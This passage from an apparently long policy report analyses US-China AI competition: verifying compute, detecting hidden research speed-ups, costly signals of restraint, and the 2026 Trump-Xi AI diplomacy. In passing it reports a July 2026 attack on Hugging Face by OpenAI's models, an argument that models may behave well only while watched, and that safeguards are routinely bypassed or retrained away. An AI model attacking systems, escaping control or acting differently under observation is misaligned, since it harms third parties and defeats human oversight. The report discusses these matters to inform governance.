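Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker for chips. Baker and colleagues would count chip-hours because AI chips have fewer other uses than electricity does and are harder to hide than algorithms. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold, and on access through cloud services. Enforcing these controls would mean tracking many of the same chips without China's help. If that is possible, tracking them with China's help should be easier. Several of the lighter measures, such as incident notices, don't involve caps.

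The fear of cheating is a reason to insist on verification, but Dodge and Hochberg's best historical example shows that verification is not enough. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it. An agreement on AI would also need governments willing to act on what inspectors found.

### What could detect a software-only speed-up?

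Much research on better algorithms needs very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, eight chips running all month would make up 0.08% of the total. If the operator disguised this as declared work, rerunning 300 parts of the log would have a 21% chance of exposing it. Lists of data centres and counts of chips would not reveal it.

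A speed-up becomes easier to detect when a laboratory tries to use its discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips. A state that made its discoveries in a small hidden laboratory would probably also want to use them to train its next model in a large declared data centre. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code there for unfamiliar methods. This review would work best during a halt, when any new method is suspicious. If both sides were still allowed to do research, new methods would be normal, and inspectors would have to judge whether they were appearing unusually fast.

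Inspectors could also have software read what AI agents are working on, which would show automated research more directly than measuring power use would. But the check would have to cover nearly every relevant chip, because a modest number of agents on a hidden cluster could continue the research unobserved.

For now, embedded assessors have the best chance of detecting a software speed-up at a laboratory that lets them in, especially if they can see how much computing power the laboratory needs to reach a given test score. For detecting a secret project, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, and rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

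Automation will weaken that safeguard by reducing the number of people who know about a project. If each person had a 2% chance of reporting it, and decided independently, a project with 100 people would have an 87% chance of exposure, while one with ten people and thousands of AI agents would have an 18% chance.

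## Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

Even perfect inspections would show a rival only how far ahead the leading state was. The rival would still have to guess what the leader meant to do with its lead. Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, which aims to ease rivals' fears about the United States' intentions without giving up its lead. The United States would commit never to threaten another state's survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy.

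This promise is narrow because it would leave the United States free to outgrow China and drive hard bargains over trade. It could therefore calm a rival that feared for its survival, but not one that feared losing every later dispute.

### Why a promise made today may not hold

One obstacle, suggested by Powell's work on shifts in power, is that a state that becomes much stronger has less to fear from breaking its promises. A $1 trillion penalty for doing so would be about 3% of America's yearly output today, but only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times as large. Other countries would also find it harder to punish a state that no longer needed them.

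The other obstacle is that a state's aims can change. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so even an official's long record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would use one.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Twenty years later Russia had a different president and a stronger army, and it seized Crimea.

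### Four ways to back a promise

A state can easily give false assurances, so one that wants others to believe it may also make a sacrifice. Political scientists call this a costly signal, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

Tying hands means making a promise more damaging to break. For example, a president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow. A sunk cost is one the state pays immediately, whatever it does later, such as the cost of a large research project to make AI models obey rules against attacking other countries. If the state also had to fund that project every year, the later payments would be installment costs. A reducible cost is one the state pays at the start but recovers by keeping its word. For example, the United States could move many of its AI chips to a country it does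 not control and use them remotely, and it would lose them if it broke its promise.

The paper's formal appendix shows which of these could hold back an aggressive state. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leading state and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The leading state promises restraint and backs the promise with a loss of 120. The table shows the results for an aggressive state once it has a decisive advantage.

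| Kind of cost | If it dominates its rival | If it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk | −20 | −120 |
| Installment | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible | −20 | 0 |

With tied hands or a reducible cost, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its promise. With the other two, it pays the 120 whether or not it keeps the promise, so it does better by breaking it. The penalty must also be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. If the penalty were only 60, the state would still gain 40 by breaking it.

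A rival could not tell from such a promise whether the leading state is aggressive, since an aggressive state would also make it to avoid a war. But a large enough penalty for breaking the promise would make either kind of state keep it, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

A sunk cost can't help the rival tell a restrained state from an aggressive one. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it also expects to gain 100 later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

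Tying hands would expose an aggressive state in one case. The state would have to fear its rival catching up so much that leaving its advantage unused would feel like a loss of 30. If breaking the promise meant losing more than 120, the state would rather fight now and lose 20 than make a promise it would have to keep. Its refusal would reveal its aims, but the rival would then attack, so the clearer signal would not prevent war.

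It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a country that ruled by force would lose the goodwill it could have kept by growing richer instead. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

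The appendix also covers changing aims. If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 40 from being dominated, it should attack once it sees more than a 50% chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive and break its promise. But a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the promise would deter a newly aggressive state too. The danger is that a later president will value domination more than anyone expected when the two sides agreed on the penalty.

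### Removing the option to dominate

A state could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that cannot design overwhelming weapons, or that would refuse to do so even if the government ordered it.

Neither is possible at present. Users regularly get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Many useful discoveries also have military uses. Better superconductors would improve hospital scanners, but they might also help a navy find submarines. A guarantee that ruled out every dangerous discovery would therefore block much ordinary science.

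AI research acceleration also makes reassurance harder, because each AI system would have to build the same guarantee into its successor. If each generation had a 95% chance of doing this correctly, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A reliable method would also be dangerous, because it would make the AI's goals very hard to change if the developers had made a mistake or had chosen bad goals on purpose.

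### What could start now

The United States could begin with diplomacy. Private assurances prove little because a state can easily give them without meaning them, but regular meetings would give China new evidence about American aims and let American officials learn whether China believed them.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. Even a rule that the government could get around would make a violation more awkward. But the United States and China would disagree about what the rule meant. Beijing might see an American model that helped defend Taiwan as violating Chinese sovereignty.

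Other proposals concern the people and procedures that control the use of force. A president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution. Congress could demand fuller reports on the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, some of which only a few of its members and staff now hear about. It could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, but it would have to word the law to cover AI cyberattacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

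None of the recent bills to strengthen Congress's control over war became law, and the Trump administration said it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. New rules on AI weapons could also alarm a rival, which might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming. If China were the leading state, it would need different measures, because its legislature does not independently check the Communist Party's leaders. Patell and Guest leave how other countries could show restraint to future research.

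The stronger proposals mostly need technology that does not exist yet:

- **Hardware limits** would use FlexHEGs to keep models from having certain abilities.
- **Active shields** are weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Each side would have to be sure that the other could not fool the sensors, remove the lock or keep an ordinary arsenal in reserve. A missile that disabled itself over a particular country would be simpler to build and check.
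- **Automatic degradation** would damage or lock a state's own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. A forged signal could set this off by mistake.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But the penalty could apply only to Iran, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018.

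Moving chips abroad as collateral, or "escrow", needs less new technology. The host country would have to be able to destroy the chips as soon as the United States broke its promise, or American forces might take them back. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these stronger measures today, and are not sure it should.

### Why a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

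A rival that is unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage needs less reassurance. Suppose Chinese officials see a 75% chance that AI can bring one and, if it can, a 75% chance that the United States will get it. If they are also 95% sure that the United States would use it to destroy their state, the overall chance of that outcome is 53%. In the earlier example, where attacking was half as bad as the loss they feared, they would attack if that chance were above 50%. Measures that cut the 95% to 85% would lower the overall chance to 48%, and they would wait.

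If the officials had been certain of the first two points, the same measures would have left the total at 85%. The United States would then have had to persuade them that its intentions were probably good, which is much harder than creating a little more doubt. Reassurance could also wear off. If American models improved so quickly that both 75% figures rose to 90%, the total would rise to 69%.

A rival may also expect to catch up eventually. If it thought an American advantage would last three years, a promise would need to hold for only that long, and the president who made it might still be in office.

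In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little control over such claims, because AI companies are louder and want to impress investors.

### Promises from both sides

Mazarr wants the leading state and its rival to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This could complement the promise that Patell and Guest propose, since the rival would be more willing to rule out an attack if it did not expect the leader to destroy it later.

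Mazarr does not expect pledges alone to overcome the distrust between the two countries. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence on rivals' AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Its main element is resilience, which means protecting the AI industry, power grids and other essential services so that the country could survive an attack and retaliate.

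The strategy depends on AI advancing gradually, as Mazarr expects. If progress were sudden, a state might fall far behind before it could respond, and leaders would be most tempted to break the pledges when they mattered most.

The strategy's aims also conflict. Mazarr would hide parts of the American AI industry but also offer rivals more transparency. Mueller warns that a state can't make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Measures such as backup systems and better ways to trace a cyberattack avoid this problem because they protect a state without giving it much more power to attack.

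Frelinger and Mueller rely even less on trust. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This would mainly reassure the country that adopted it. China would have less reason to attack if it were confident of surviving in second place, but it would have to build that confidence through its own preparations. American tools for countering Chinese weapons might even alarm Beijing if they could also disable those weapons before a war.

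### Is restraint a concession?

Some Americans would object to giving up an advantage to please an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would serve the United States, which would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the peace rather than to win. In 1972, for example, it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that strictly limited missile defences, leaving both countries open to retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it.

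A more serious worry, which Patell and Guest raise themselves, is that a state that can make binding promises becomes easier to coerce. If Washington found a believable way to promise not to destroy China, Beijing might demand an equally firm promise not to defend Taiwan.

Hendrycks and Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, take the opposing view that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. But they concede that their measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was confident the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it for conquest. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely that extreme case is. Neither government currently seems to expect a decisive advantage soon, so modest reassurance could still work.

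Mueller is more hopeful about reassuring other countries than about reassuring China. In Perry World House's collection, he argues that reputations change slowly and that actions matter more than words, so a country racing to build AGI will have trouble looking harmless. He suggests that including allies in an American project might help if Beijing expected them to restrain Washington. Rewards could also help, such as technology exchanges that continued only while both sides behaved well. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because peace under an American oil embargo looked worse than a war it might lose. China would have more to lose by attacking if it shared in the benefits of American AI.

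### Can others believe in restraint while research stays hidden?

A rival can check a promise about how a state uses its AI, such as a promise not to invade, more easily than a promise about research, because an invasion would be obvious. But the penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh the gain, and a rival that can't see the research can't tell how large the gain has become. If a state stood to gain 80 by breaking its promise, the threat of losing chips worth 100 held abroad would be enough to outweigh that. A hidden research speed-up could then raise the gain to 200 without the rival knowing, and the penalty would no longer be enough.

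Hidden research is even worse for foreclosure guarantees. The rival would have to confirm that every AI system it knew about was harmless and that no powerful ones were hidden from it, because a single secret laboratory could make the guarantee worthless.

Secrecy can reassure a rival for a while, because a rival that sees little progress may doubt that the leading state is close to a decisive advantage. But if the rival discovered a large hidden lead, it would have reason to fear the lead and to suspect that the leading state's promises had been meant to hide it. A state that wants others to believe its promise should therefore make it, and put up the penalty for breaking it, before it has a lead worth hiding.

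AI Futures' *AI 2040* would avoid the problem by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. No state would have a secret lead to make promises about. The plan would also delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a standoff in which states threaten each other's computing power. American officials who wanted to keep their lead would probably prefer to promise restraint, even though rivals would find such a promise much harder to check than public research.

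## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. American officials said the two countries had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had promised to show the other how fast its AI research was progressing. Public statements also matter, because a government that does not expect superintelligence, or doubts that it would upset the balance of power, has little reason to attack a rival's laboratories.

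### What American leaders say

In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The commission can only advise, so its recommendation is evidence of what some people in Washington wanted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" (quoted in Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*).

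The Trump administration talks mostly about winning in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, according to Nonzero's *Trump the China Dove?*. Within days China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The US news site Axios warned in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column on the administration's AI policy, that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

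In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That month Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A Chinese analyst could cite Trump's remarks as evidence of a race or the companies' slowdowns as evidence against one, but could not verify either slowdown from outside.

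Trump's favourite term for AI, "super intelligence", makes his beliefs harder to judge. On 22 September he told the United Nations that American documents would use the term for the technology and that he would encourage it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, which gave regulators 60 days to define the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The term may now refer to an ordinary chatbot in official American documents, so a Chinese officer who found a Pentagon budget for "super intelligence" could easily mistake it for a bid for dominance.

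In October Trump said that AI must not become "too super", according to *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. The remark suggests that he has heard warnings about losing control of AI, but it is weak evidence that he expects AI to give one country power over all others.

### What Chinese leaders say

China's official plans concentrate on using AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 seeks to spread AI through industry, science and public services.

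Xi Jinping has repeatedly stressed control over AI. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI's development, according to Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. Two months later, in Washington, he said that AI should always be under human control. He may have been referring to the Communist Party's control as well as the danger of runaway machines. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI"), argues that the Party can't separate its pursuit of AI from the need to preserve its own control.

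Some Chinese statements sound more competitive. In September the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, promoted an article on how AI is changing scientific research. The summary, *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026), described the leading powers as competing to lead this change and China's aim as "asymmetric" catching up and overtaking. The article was about science in general, and "asymmetric" could mean that China should build on its own strengths, but an American analyst might suspect a plan for a secret lead.

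Chinese companies have gone further than the government. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) says Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence challenges the common view that China cares only about practical uses. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

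Other Chinese writers give reasons for patience. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. On the eve of the Washington summit, Zhou (2026) wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap between the two countries' best models was steadily narrowing. A leader who agreed with either would have little reason to attack American laboratories.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

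On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports.

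Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It did not call for slowing AI down. The translation of its term 智能爆发 is also debatable. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could be any rapid improvement, with or without a feedback loop.

Earlier Chinese writing makes the article look less like a sudden change. In July *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), an essay about that month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Zhong reported that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but also quoted a prominent sceptic. Zhong rejected giving up AI development and wanted faster progress on governing it.

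On 5 November Fan (2026), a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, made a more technical argument in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?"). Fan doubted that developers could build a general AI first and add safeguards later, because a model might behave well only while it detected that people were watching. Fan wanted controls built in from the start.

On 20 November Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known for his work on China's internet censorship system, proposed four limits on AI. One was that AI may improve itself but must not approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How Do We Set Boundaries for Agents?"). The United States could in principle accept the same rule, but a foreign government would not know if a manager approved each new model after only a few minutes' review.

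A Party journal would be unlikely to print a warning that the Party's leaders thought ridiculous, so China's top leaders may have considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, though none of this proves that they expect one. The warning was about losing control of AI, which would endanger both countries and so gives Beijing a reason to cooperate. That danger could also give Beijing a reason to stop an American project it thought was unsafe, even if it did not fear American domination.

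### What the two sides agreed in Washington

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. The next day the White House announced a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November, ABC News reported. It also said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

News reports differ on what the arrangement is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* suggests a line of communication, while ChinaTechNews describes a formal dialogue mechanism with scheduled sessions. The difference would matter in a crisis because officials can use a permanent line at any time, but a meeting every two months would probably come too late for a government that thought it had a month to decide whether to attack.

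It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate round or described what it covered. The presidents' meeting in November may have replaced it.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, adds that by Trump's account they discussed superintelligence but did not define it.

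The Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, published by Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The table compares it with the American statements.

| Subject | American officials | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part | No mention |
| Safety | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Xi called for coordination against security risks and for human control |
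| Cooperation | US companies should keep their lead | Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Pace of AI research | No mention | No mention |
| Ways to check compliance | No mention | No mention |

Xinhua did not mention military decisions, but Bessent could still be right, because its account was short and Xi's call for human control is compatible with the agreement Bessent described. Beijing did not publicly confirm the promise in that account, however, so breaking it would be less embarrassing than breaking a promise it had confirmed. Xinhua also used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only for Trump's, even though the White House had announced an agreement on terms in September.

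The military promise is also vague. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" ones. A general could reasonably argue that AI agents breaking into a foreign network were not taking part in a major military action. A rival would also struggle to find out whether a human had approved an attack.

Ordoñez (2026) wrote in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* that Trump "offered little in actual results". At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may still accept a bilateral deal, but there would be no international body to check it.

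### Reporting an accident and revealing research

A laboratory could triple its pace of research without violating any agreement between Washington and Beijing, and a channel for reporting accidents would not reveal the speedup.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates what such a channel can do. OpenAI admitted within days that its models were responsible. In China, Zhong then treated the attack as a loss of control rather than a deliberate American act, while blaming it on American policy that pays too little attention to safety. The admission was also easy to believe because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. If a laboratory denied that its research had sped up, outsiders would have no similar evidence with which to check the denial.

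Suppose that after one alarm American officials see a 30% chance that China is secretly sprinting, and they use the channel to ask. If China would always deny sprinting when it was not, and would deny it 90% of the time when it was, a denial lowers the chance only to 28%. A request for proof, such as a visit to the laboratory, would be more informative, but it could calm the crisis or make it worse. Suppose China would agree to a visit 60% of the time if it had nothing to hide, but only 10% of the time if it was sprinting. Agreement would then lower the chance to 7%, while refusal would raise it to 49%, just below the 50% at which an attack looked worthwhile in the simplest earlier example.

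### A first step or empty talk?

Many analysts doubt that the two governments will cooperate much. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Analysts told CBS News (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*) that the race could end in disaster for everyone. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) imagines Xi answering an American request to slow down by telling Trump to do something about his own AI.

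Others see room for narrow agreements. Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) says that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) similarly warns against dismissing the two leaders. According to Clark's *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND wants the United States to prepare for agreements that are not yet possible, partly by developing technology to verify them.

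The hopeful view is reasonable if the aim is to slow a crisis. A warning that AI agents had escaped could be useful before anyone had verified it, because the other side could check its own networks while it waited. This works only if the official who answers the call knows what is happening in their own country's laboratories. Both governments could improve the channel without trusting each other, by requiring their own companies to report accidents quickly.

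The diplomacy has so far done almost nothing to stop a secret race. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A permanent contact on each side, or a shared definition of an AI emergency, would be better evidence of progress than another promise of human control.

### How chip controls look from the other side

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Meanwhile, Xi was promoting cooperation on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

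Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could see the same policy as an attempt to weaken their country before a contest. They would have more reason to act early if they expected the restrictions to leave China further behind every year than if they believed, as Zhou does, that China was catching up anyway.

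China's preference for its own chips is just as ambiguous. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, and that he thought it was probably many years behind. A more worried American official might conclude that Beijing was preparing for a war that would cut off foreign supplies, but ordinary industrial policy or a sensible reaction to American rules that keep changing would look much the same.

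The restrictions on rented chips may also make Chinese research harder to monitor. A laboratory that rents computing power abroad leaves bills and usage records with a foreign company. If it moves the work to a data centre in China, American officials will probably find it much harder to obtain such records.
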